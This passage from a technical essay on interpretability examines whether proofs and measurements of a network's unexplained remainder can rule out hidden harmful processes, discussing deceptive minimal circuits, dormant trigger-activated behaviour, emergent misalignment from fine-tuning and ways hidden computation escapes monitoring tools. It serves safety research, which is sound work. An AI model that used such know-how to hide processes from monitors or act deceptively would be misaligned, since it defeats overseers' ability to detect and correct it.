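The test networks are small transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only $64^4$, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so it is feasible to check them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

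The head attends to large numbers and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input (12, 40, 38, 25), 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38 and 92 per cent of the total, so it becomes the answer.

The first shortcut uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. Roughly, this means a mixture of distracting numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. If the network is right on (12, 40, 12, 25), (38, 40, 38, 25) and a few similar inputs, it must also be right on (12, 40, 38, 25). The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, in the worst order for each. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

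Sub-cubic proofs calculate the worst case for each part of the network separately and add these up, without checking any three numbers together.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

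The averaging step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of the network contributes 0 when the second number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part contributes 10 when that number is small and 0 when it is large. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. If we know that the other part depends almost entirely on the second number, we can add its average for each value of that number to the first part before taking the minimum, which gives 10. For these networks, this step doubled the proved accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

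The last column of the table comes closest to measuring the remainder. It gives the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour in full if the structure assumed by the proof were exactly right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it requires looking up 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The sub-cubic proof cuts that number by a factor of about 130,000, but this still leaves nearly as many values as the network has parameters (8,320), so on this measure the explanation is hardly more compact than the weights.

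These proofs limit how much the unexplained parts of the network can harm its performance on the task. Because the program sets those parts to their worst values, the 70.2 per cent bound holds whatever they compute, within the range their weights allow. The cubic bound still allows errors on nearly 800,000 inputs, however, and those inputs could all share some trigger. None of the proofs limits what else the network computes. Even the brute-force result would be unchanged if a second head counted the odd numbers and wrote the count where it affected no logit.

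### Why small errors add up

The shorter proofs give looser bounds because of errors that have no known structure. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices, and one pattern in the resulting table of scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the table by that pattern alone is fairly safe. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial.

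The dimensions of the matrices suggest why, since each score is a sum of $32^3=32{,}768$ products. Errors of 0.001 in each product would typically mostly cancel, like the noise from unused mechanisms in the previous section, and add up to only about 0.18. But a proof has to allow for the case in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to about 33. Gross and colleagues could rule out that case only by multiplying the matrices out, which the short proof was supposed to avoid. They expect the problem to recur in deeper networks, where errors from one layer feed into the next.

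### Modular addition and group operations

The networks above have no MLP, and an MLP's nonlinear step makes it harder to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines the MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent a number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos ka,\sin ka)$, for each of a few frequencies $k$. They also knew that the MLP doubles an angle, from $k(a+b)/2$ to $k(a+b)$, but had confirmed this only by trying every input.

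Yip and colleagues found that each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under a curve. Together, the neurons for a given frequency approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The error from approximating the integral with rectangles depends on their widths and the steepness of the curve, so one can bound it from the weights without running any inputs. The proved bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four frequencies, where 1 would be uninformative, while the true error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound therefore confirms that the explanation has some content, but it is more than ten times too loose. It also covers only the accuracy of the integral, which is one step in the network,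 and not the accuracy of the network's answers.

In the same network, a small remainder that could be mistaken for noise helps with the task. A single frequency explains more than 96 per cent of the variation in the input to most neurons. The largest part of the rest is nearly always at twice that frequency. This smaller component adds to the score of the right answer for certain pairs of numbers on which the main mechanism gives only a weak signal.

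Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, study a harder task. The network is given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to name the result of doing one after the other. From their explanation of the network, they build an idealised version so symmetrical that a single run establishes its accuracy on all 14,400 pairs. They then bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences between the networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

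The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It established an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 trained networks, and for about half it proved nothing. Many of the networks for which it failed didn't work as the explanation claimed, which Wu and colleagues discovered only because of the failure. An earlier explanation of the same task gave a bound of zero for every network, although intervention experiments had seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the earlier explanation could not be true and got similar results.

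A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is weaker evidence against it, because the looseness may come from an inefficient way of turning the explanation into a proof.

### Guarantees about the rest of a circuit

Hadad and colleagues, whose four senses of "minimal" appear in the background section, prove statements about circuits in image networks. In one of their guarantees, a circuit $C$ has to match the full network $G$ on every input $z$ in a continuous region $\mathcal Z$, such as all images within a small distance of some chosen ones:

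$$\big\|f_C(z\mid \overline C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\big\|\le\delta\quad\text{for all }z\in\mathcal Z$$

The vector $\alpha$ holds the fixed values given to the components outside the circuit, $\overline C$. A second guarantee covers a fixed input and any values those components could take on inputs in the region. To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and its circuit into one larger network and pass it to an automated verifier. On the networks they tested, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

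The second guarantee is unusually relevant to a remainder because it shows that components outside the circuit cannot move the circuit's output more than $\delta$ from the network's, whatever state they reach in the region. However, the regions are small neighbourhoods of chosen images, and a process that never affects the output satisfies the condition trivially. The checks also take a lot of computation. A search that guarantees even local minimality may need a number of verifier runs that grows with the square of the number of components.

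### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group that supported the work on compact proofs, concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes the difficulty to having to prove that structure is absent. For example, mathematicians are confident that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because nobody has found a reason for any digit to be more common, but they can't prove it.

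ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats parts of a network as unrelated until someone identifies a connection between them. For the largest-of-four networks, a heuristic version of the cubic proof gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. But such an estimate isn't a guarantee, and a newly discovered connection can overturn it.

To judge heuristic explanations, ARC counts bits of surprise:

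$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given those facts. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

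| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the second row has $256\log_2(4/3)=106.25$ bits left. In the last row, the two halves of the circuit are exact opposites, so the output has the form "X or not X", which is always TRUE. The full explanation takes 23 bits, for a net saving of 233 bits.

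These numbers assume that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and they would change under a different assumption. The count also covers only the behaviour someone has chosen to explain, so adding gates that never reach the output would leave the total at 23.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. It defines a full understanding as an explanation with no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. The networks in the main case study read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

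The smallest of them takes two numbers as input, has ten parameters and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. The difference between its two logits has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with different coefficients in six regions of the plane. The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for which coefficient is larger in four of the regions, and 22 for the coincidence that the coefficients in the other two regions agree to about one part in 2,000. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation involved. The argument uses every parameter and so leaves no remainder, which is rare for a trained network.

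ARC more or less understands a version with 32 parameters but not one with 432. In the larger network, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time on lists of ten numbers, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. The other 11 are still unexplained, even though the network is far smaller than any language model and was trained for a single task. Most of these 11 have denser connections, and the same analysis did not work on them.

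### Estimates that compete with sampling

Since 2025 ARC has put less weight on counting bits and more on a practical test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, one can estimate its average output at least as accurately as by running random inputs through it, for the same amount of computation. With enough time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, the squared error should be at most

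$$\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)],$$

which is the expected squared error of sampling. The estimate has to come from the network's structure. If the known structure suggests an average of 0 and a hundred tested inputs all give 1, ARC's estimator may count only those hundred. It can't assume that untested inputs behave the same way.

This restriction would be valuable for rare behaviour. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to observe one disaster, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply them. The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm needs to use it.

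By 2026 ARC had a method that beats sampling on average for MLPs with random weights, and had launched a public contest to improve it. Trained networks are harder. *Low probability estimation* reports that in Hilton's experiments on language models of one to four layers, methods that use a model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than the best methods that use only inputs and outputs. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find structure and use it in an estimate.

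Under widely held cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can find every hidden behaviour in a trained network, even with full access to its weights. ARC hopes to get around this limit by monitoring training and recording the network's structure as it forms.

### What finite experiments can certify

When a claim about a mechanism can't be proved, a statistical guarantee may still be possible. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims a finite experiment can certify and how many trials that takes.

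They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. To find out which units carry the answer, they used interchange interventions, which replace the activations of a set of units with those from a different string. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that makes the answer match the other string more than 90 per cent of the time. Six units have only 64 subsets, so the sizes are exact: two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. All 30 networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the share of units needed to carry the answer ranged from a third to two-thirds.

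The size also depends on the threshold. During the training of one network, the size fell from 4 to 3 between two checkpoints because the best set of three units reached the 90 per cent threshold.

In larger networks, researchers have to sample. He and colleagues prove that certifying a claim with error probability $\alpha$ takes on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the real network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. If a set has a success rate $p$ and the threshold is $\tau$, it is approximately

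$$D^*\approx\frac{(p-\tau)^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)},$$

so halving the gap quadruples the cost. With a threshold of 90 per cent and an error probability of 5 per cent, certifying a success rate of 92 per cent takes at least 1,300 trials. A rate of 91 per cent takes 5,200, and a rate of 90.1 per cent more than 500,000. The tests that He and colleagues ran on circuits took between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

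The usual practice of reading a score off a batch of prompts gives much less protection against false claims. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The new certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 tests on language models.

He and colleagues then registered 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted how many interventions each would take to certify. They certified 220, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim. Each claim has the form "some set of at most $k$ heads suffices", so finding one such set proves it. Showing that no smaller set suffices takes many more interventions, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out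 all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Where both kinds of claim succeeded, the circuit size is certified exactly. For recalling a country's capital, the circuit had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

The upper bound on unrelated components in the background section, $r\le n-s_{\min}$, requires the kind of claim that is harder to prove, and these certificates don't fully establish it. They show that, on prompts from fixed templates, a few heads can switch the answer at the last token while the rest of the network runs normally. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit had to do the task with the other heads ablated. Even if three heads could do that, up to 573 of the 576 heads in the largest of those three models could still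 be unrelated to the task.

No number of trials can settle some claims about a network's internal organisation. He and colleagues construct two networks whose outputs have the same probabilities at a given delay. In one, the units all feed each other, and in the other they form a simple chain. No experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. But if one of four units goes unrecorded, networks with very different internal organisation can still produce identical data, however long the experiment runs.

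## Does a small remainder rule out a hidden side process?

Suppose researchers do prove a tight bound, so that all but one per cent of a network's components demonstrably contribute to its task. To conclude that the network runs no harmful side process, they would need an argument along these lines:

1. A side process needs computation.
2. That computation takes place in components that don't serve the task.
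3. Interpretability tools put an upper limit $B$ on the number of those components.
4. $B$ is smaller than $h_{\min}$, the fewest components a harmful process could have.

Let $h$ be the number of components in the hidden process and $r$ the number unrelated to the task. Then

$$h\le r\le B<h_{\min},$$

so any hidden process is too small to be harmful. The reasoning is valid, and any doubts have to be about the premises.

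### A network with nothing to spare

A hidden process takes computation, but it is hard to show that a network with none to spare couldn't run one. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, imagines searching for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might return a "daemon", an agent with goals of its own that predicts well because only good predictors survive the search. It may stop predicting well under other conditions. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a daemon. Such a circuit has $s_{\min}=n$, so the bound $r\le n-s_{\min}$ from the background section is zero, which is the most favorable case for arguing that a small remainder rules out a hidden process.

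Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit can't be a daemon. A daemon must decide whether to predict well, and on this problem the answer is always yes. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and can never decide otherwise. The natural way to prove this would be to give a procedure that turns any daemon into the smaller circuit, but no efficient procedure can do that if someone has scrambled the daemon cryptographically.

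The intuition also applies only to an agent that treats good predictions as a means to something else. A commenter raised human evolution as a problem case. People want tasty food and friends, which used to lead to much the same result as calculating how to maximise their number of descendants. A circuit that pursues food and friends directly may well be smaller than one that derives them from reproductive fitness. It has no extra reasoning step to remove, and all of its computation serves the task, so it has no remainder. Its goal is still wrong, because it would go on pursuing food and friends where they no longer lead to descendants.

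*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that even a minimal circuit can contain an agent with ulterior motives. Selecting for speed ought to work against such an agent, because it has to spend time checking whether it is still in training. In Hubinger's counterexample, the tasks have the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples", and the fastest way to do them all is to train a model on the examples and then run it. The smallest circuit for the whole family then contains an efficient search for models, but the models it finds need not be efficient. If the search favours simple models, and the simplest model for some task is deceptive, the minimal circuit will find that model and run it.

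How much this settles depends on the two "ifs". One commenter objected that searching also adds computation, so the smallest circuit would contain the results of the search instead of the search itself. Hubinger replied that stored results take more room with each added task, while a learning procedure needs a fixed amount of computation per task. Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof uses no property of deception or search. It shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive minimal circuit. The argument that this ever happens is informal. A later commenter on Christiano's post accepted Hubinger's answer but still had some hope for penalising computation, provided that any search inside the model follows the same rule.

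Trained networks are far from minimal. Apart from a mild pressure towards small weights, ordinary training does little to remove a process that the task doesn't need.

### Listing every feature

One could also examine what the network computes instead of measuring how much it computes. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the aims of Anthropic's interpretability work, Chris Olah (2023) wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold on every input, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs. Olah suggests that researchers could enumerate a complete set of features, which would cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense", but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

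A complete list of the model's features would make the size comparison unnecessary, because there would be no remainder that could contain a hidden process. But any model that can follow a crime novel must have features for lying, so the list would include them. To rule out deception, one would have to show that these features take no part in the circuits that produce the model's own statements to users, which requires an account of the circuits as well as the features. The dictionaries described earlier are also incomplete, since they all leave a reconstruction error.

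### Components with two jobs

The inequality fails most easily at its first step, $h\le r$, which assumes that the hidden process shares no components with the computation that serves the task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained models that are themselves optimisers, with an objective that may differ from the loss that training minimised. If a model contains a general planning method, that method could serve more than one objective.

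Suppose a network has 10,000 components, and 3,000 of them hold the knowledge and planning it needs for its task. A hidden process could use those 3,000 plus 5 of its own. It would then use about 30% of the network, but only those 5 components would be unrelated to the task. An analyst could correctly prove that at most 100 components are unrelated to the task even with the hidden process present.

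This kind of sharing has limits. While a planner works on the next step of the task, its components can't also run a different plan unless the two are in superposition. Shone and Dunlap's samples suggest that this is uncommon on ordinary inputs. But a hidden process could read results that the network computes for the task anyway, such as what the user wants, or use the planner at tokens where the task hardly needs it. The shared components would still count as serving the task.

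Evidence of reuse comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Models fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, sometimes start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. This effect bears on where harmful computation comes from, though it isn't a side process, since it shows in the answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suggest that the training may use a representation the model already has.

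In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a representation in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read each response twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in the residual stream reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in the 5,120-dimensional stream. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

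Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing this subspace from its activations. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without the removal. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's signal to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Perhaps one small subspace carries both the narrow lesson and the broad one, which would be double duty. A duller explanation is that the model learned little from the data and so had nothing to generalise. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, because it involves no training. It suggests that directions the model already has for representing a speaker's character can make its answers harmful. Someone looking for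 components unrelated to the task would have no reason to pick these out, since predicting text often depends on who is speaking. (All of this comes from one model.)

### No effect, or no activity

Most of the tools judge a component by its effect on the output, so an analyst is likely to count a hidden process as serving the task if ablating it changes the output. Otherwise, the process ends up in the remainder with the idle parts. A valid upper bound on hidden processing therefore has to include all the idle parts, which can be most of the neurons in some layers.

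An analyst can shrink the remainder by discarding components that are never active on task inputs. In the ten-unit network, this step left exactly the two units of the side process. But it works only if the process runs during the analysis. A dormant process, which runs only on a particular input, looks the same as a dead neuron until that input appears, so the analyst would discard it too. Strictly speaking, a dormant process isn't a side process, so even a sound version of the argument would not cover it.

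The discussion under Christiano's post includes an extreme case, a model that kills everyone when it receives an edict signed by the pope. The model can recognise the signature, but its testers can't forge it, so they can't produce the input that triggers the behaviour. The proposed remedy is to find the part of the model that checks the signature and run the model as if the check had succeeded.

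This avoids having to guess the trigger, but someone has to recognise the check first, and under the cryptographic assumptions mentioned in the previous section, no efficient method can do that in every case. Switching on inactive components one at a time would reveal a check whose result is held in a single component, but it would miss harmful behaviour that requires several components to be active together, much as ablating one component at a time misses backup copies.

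### How small a harmful part can be

The bound also has to be smaller than the smallest harmful process. Nobody knows how small that is, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour by training very few parameters.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a method that Edward Turner and others introduced in 2025. The method keeps all the original weights fixed and trains only an added rank-one matrix $uv^{\top}$, the same kind of piece that VPD splits a network's weights into. A rank-one matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $d+k$ numbers to train. That is 10,240 for a square matrix as wide as this model's residual stream, and between about half and twice as many for the other weight matrices in the model's layers. These counts are roughly one millionth of the model's 14 billion parameters.

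A remainder of one per cent is far larger than this. One per cent of 14 billion parameters is 140 million, enough for more than 13,000 such changes. To rule out even one by size alone, an analyst would have to account for about 99.9999 per cent of the model.

Counting features instead of parameters gives a similar figure. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They labelled one of the ten "toxic persona". Adding its direction alone to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

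For a useful skill, the number can be far smaller. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers for a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when all the parameters were trained. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores for one of the sets, 76 and 88 per cent. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit. If harmful changes follow the same pattern, the bound would have to be tighter for larger models.

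These counts understate how much of the model changes. Each of the 13 numbers multiplies a fixed random matrix that acts on the strongest directions of the model's existing weight matrices, so the change reaches weights throughout the model. A rank-one change to a square matrix likewise alters all 26 million of its entries, or about 0.2 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for the problems and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers.

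A tiny change can have a large effect because it redirects capabilities the network already has. If a hidden process reuses the task's planning and knowledge, its own components might be little larger than such a change, and the comparison is fair. If it needs its own planner, $h_{\min}$ is presumably much larger, and a bound of one per cent might rule it out. None of these experiments gives a lower limit on $h_{\min}$ for that case.

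Emergent misalignment is also more fragile than the early reports implied. Rao and colleagues found that 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and keep it aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, bad advice could misalign the model again. In Nadaf's runs, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while models trained on the same code presented as teaching material, which should have been harmless, did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. These results cast more doubt on the explanations of the effect than on how few numbers it takes to produce it.

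### What an incomplete account is worth

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks how much of a model one would have to understand to show that it has no deceptive circuit, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough. Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because its errors should differ from those of other methods.

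In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin suggests, as a rough guide, that it would be useful to pick up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps. How well those techniques fill the gaps depends on whether the methods fail independently. If two methods each miss a tenth of hidden processes independently, only a hundredth will escape both. If they miss the same tenth, for example because those processes are dormant, the second method adds nothing.

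Others hope for more. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the essay that prompted Nanda's post, Dario Amodei (2025) suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which they can now find only by trial. Olah's "never" claims are equally ambitious. This is appealing if a single failure could be catastrophic, since a capable system might look for any gap in the defences. But Nanda says in the same interview that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either.

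To avoid this problem, a commenter on Nanda's post proposed that if you understand 99.9 per cent of a model, you could run only that part. This seems better than trying to infer from the remainder's small size that it is harmless. Deleting a pure side process does not reduce performance, and deleting the remainder would also remove any dormant process in it.

Reaching 99.9 per cent is difficult. One reply estimated that existing explanations account for no more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Another warned that a reconstruction can carry information its labels don't describe, for instance in the exact strengths of its features, and that many rules which each make sense might combine to do something unexpected. VPD's results are also discouraging, because running only the 2.1 per cent of living pieces needed at a typical token lowered performance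 by the equivalent of most of the pretraining compute. Even a perfect version of the commenter's method would keep every component that the task needs, including any that a hidden process also uses.

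## Models known to compute something besides their visible task

In some experiments, researchers know in advance that a model computes something its visible task doesn't need, because they told it to, trained it to or gave it the opportunity to. They can use these cases to check whether measuring the remainder would have revealed the extra computation.

### A second task during copying

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, the visible task of copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They also told it to concentrate on citrus fruits or work out 3² − 2 while writing. This second task left no trace in the copied sentence, so the researchers looked for it in the residual stream with a new tool, the Jacobian lens.

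The lens estimates what a state in the middle of the network tends to make the model say, either at once or later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is a matrix that records how much each number in the final stream at position $t'$ changes when each number in the earlier stream changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

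$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's own last steps, which are normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ that produces the logits:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones.

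The lens is useful for finding side processes because it averages effects over contexts. Suppose activity along some direction raises the logit of "orange" by 2 in a quarter of contexts and does nothing in the rest. Its average effect is 0.5, so the lens will tend to list "orange" whenever the direction is active, even in contexts where ablating the direction would not change the output.

When the model was partway through copying "crookedly", "orange" topped the list over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. In the arithmetic trial, the list went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven" at successively later layers. In both trials, the last few layers switched to the next piece of the word the model was copying.

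Over many such trials, the target almost never topped the list when the prompt gave no instruction about it. When the prompt told the model to think about the target, it came first in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. It also sometimes came first when the prompt said to ignore it, though much less often. The scoring was lenient, because a trial counted as a success if the target came first at any layer and any position. Mentioning a concept also worked almost as well as telling the model to focus on it, so the citrus result may partly reflect the mention of citrus in the prompt. The arithmetic result is better evidence, because the prompt contains neither nine nor seven and the model had to compute them.

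In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while either thinking about a named concept or not thinking about it, and they repeated this for 40 concepts. The model copied the sentence perfectly every time, but the concept reached the top five at some point in nearly every trial under both instructions.

If the task is copying, the arithmetic is a side process in the sense used here, so neither ablation nor an attribution graph would identify it. Comparing activity on the same sentence with and without the instruction could isolate the arithmetic, but that requires knowing when the second task is running.

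The model seems limited in how much it can compute besides its visible task. It could hold two concepts at once, even at a single token, but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept.

### Reasoning in less than a tenth of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activity that the lens can read. They measured it by approximating each activation as a sum of a few lens vectors, directions that each correspond to a single token. About 25 of these vectors were active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

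This small part carries much of the model's multi-step reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal. The word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced activity along the "spider" vector with activity along the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

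A second experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activity. Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping only that part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping only the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its normal values, swapping the remainder redirected the answer in only 6 per cent of trials, so most of the remainder's effect had also passed through the J-space.

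They then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. That is a slight overstatement, because the experiment left earlier and later layers alone and kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens.

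This result is discouraging for attempts to bound hidden computation by variance. An account that explained 90 per cent of the variance in every layer could omit nearly everything the model uses for multi-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues found the same mismatch in a small network they built for the purpose, but here it occurs in a commercial language model.

The lens doesn't provide a total either, because much computation happens outside the J-space. When the model continues a passage with fixed line lengths, it breaks each line at about the right column, so it must track the number of characters. No numbers appear in the lens while the model does this, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties along the lens vectors doesn't move the line break. If someone asks for the count, numbers do appear, and the same change alters the answer. A side process that worked like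 the line counter would not show up in the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues list other limits:

- The lens only has vectors for single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words.
- It gives an unordered list, with no indication of how the concepts relate to one another.
- Some lists make no sense to a human reader.
- The first third of the network gives mostly noise, and it isn't clear whether those layers hold nothing readable or the lens fails there.
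- Nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

They therefore don't claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch a harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

### Computation for later tokens

A language model may prepare for later tokens whenever it reads text, not only during unusual tasks such as copying while doing sums. The 2024 paper *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* calls this "pre-caching" and contrasts it with "breadcrumbs", another explanation for why activations at one position help at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that help most at the current position also happen to help later, so the model does no extra computation.

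One experiment used a task that practically forces a network to pre-cache. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

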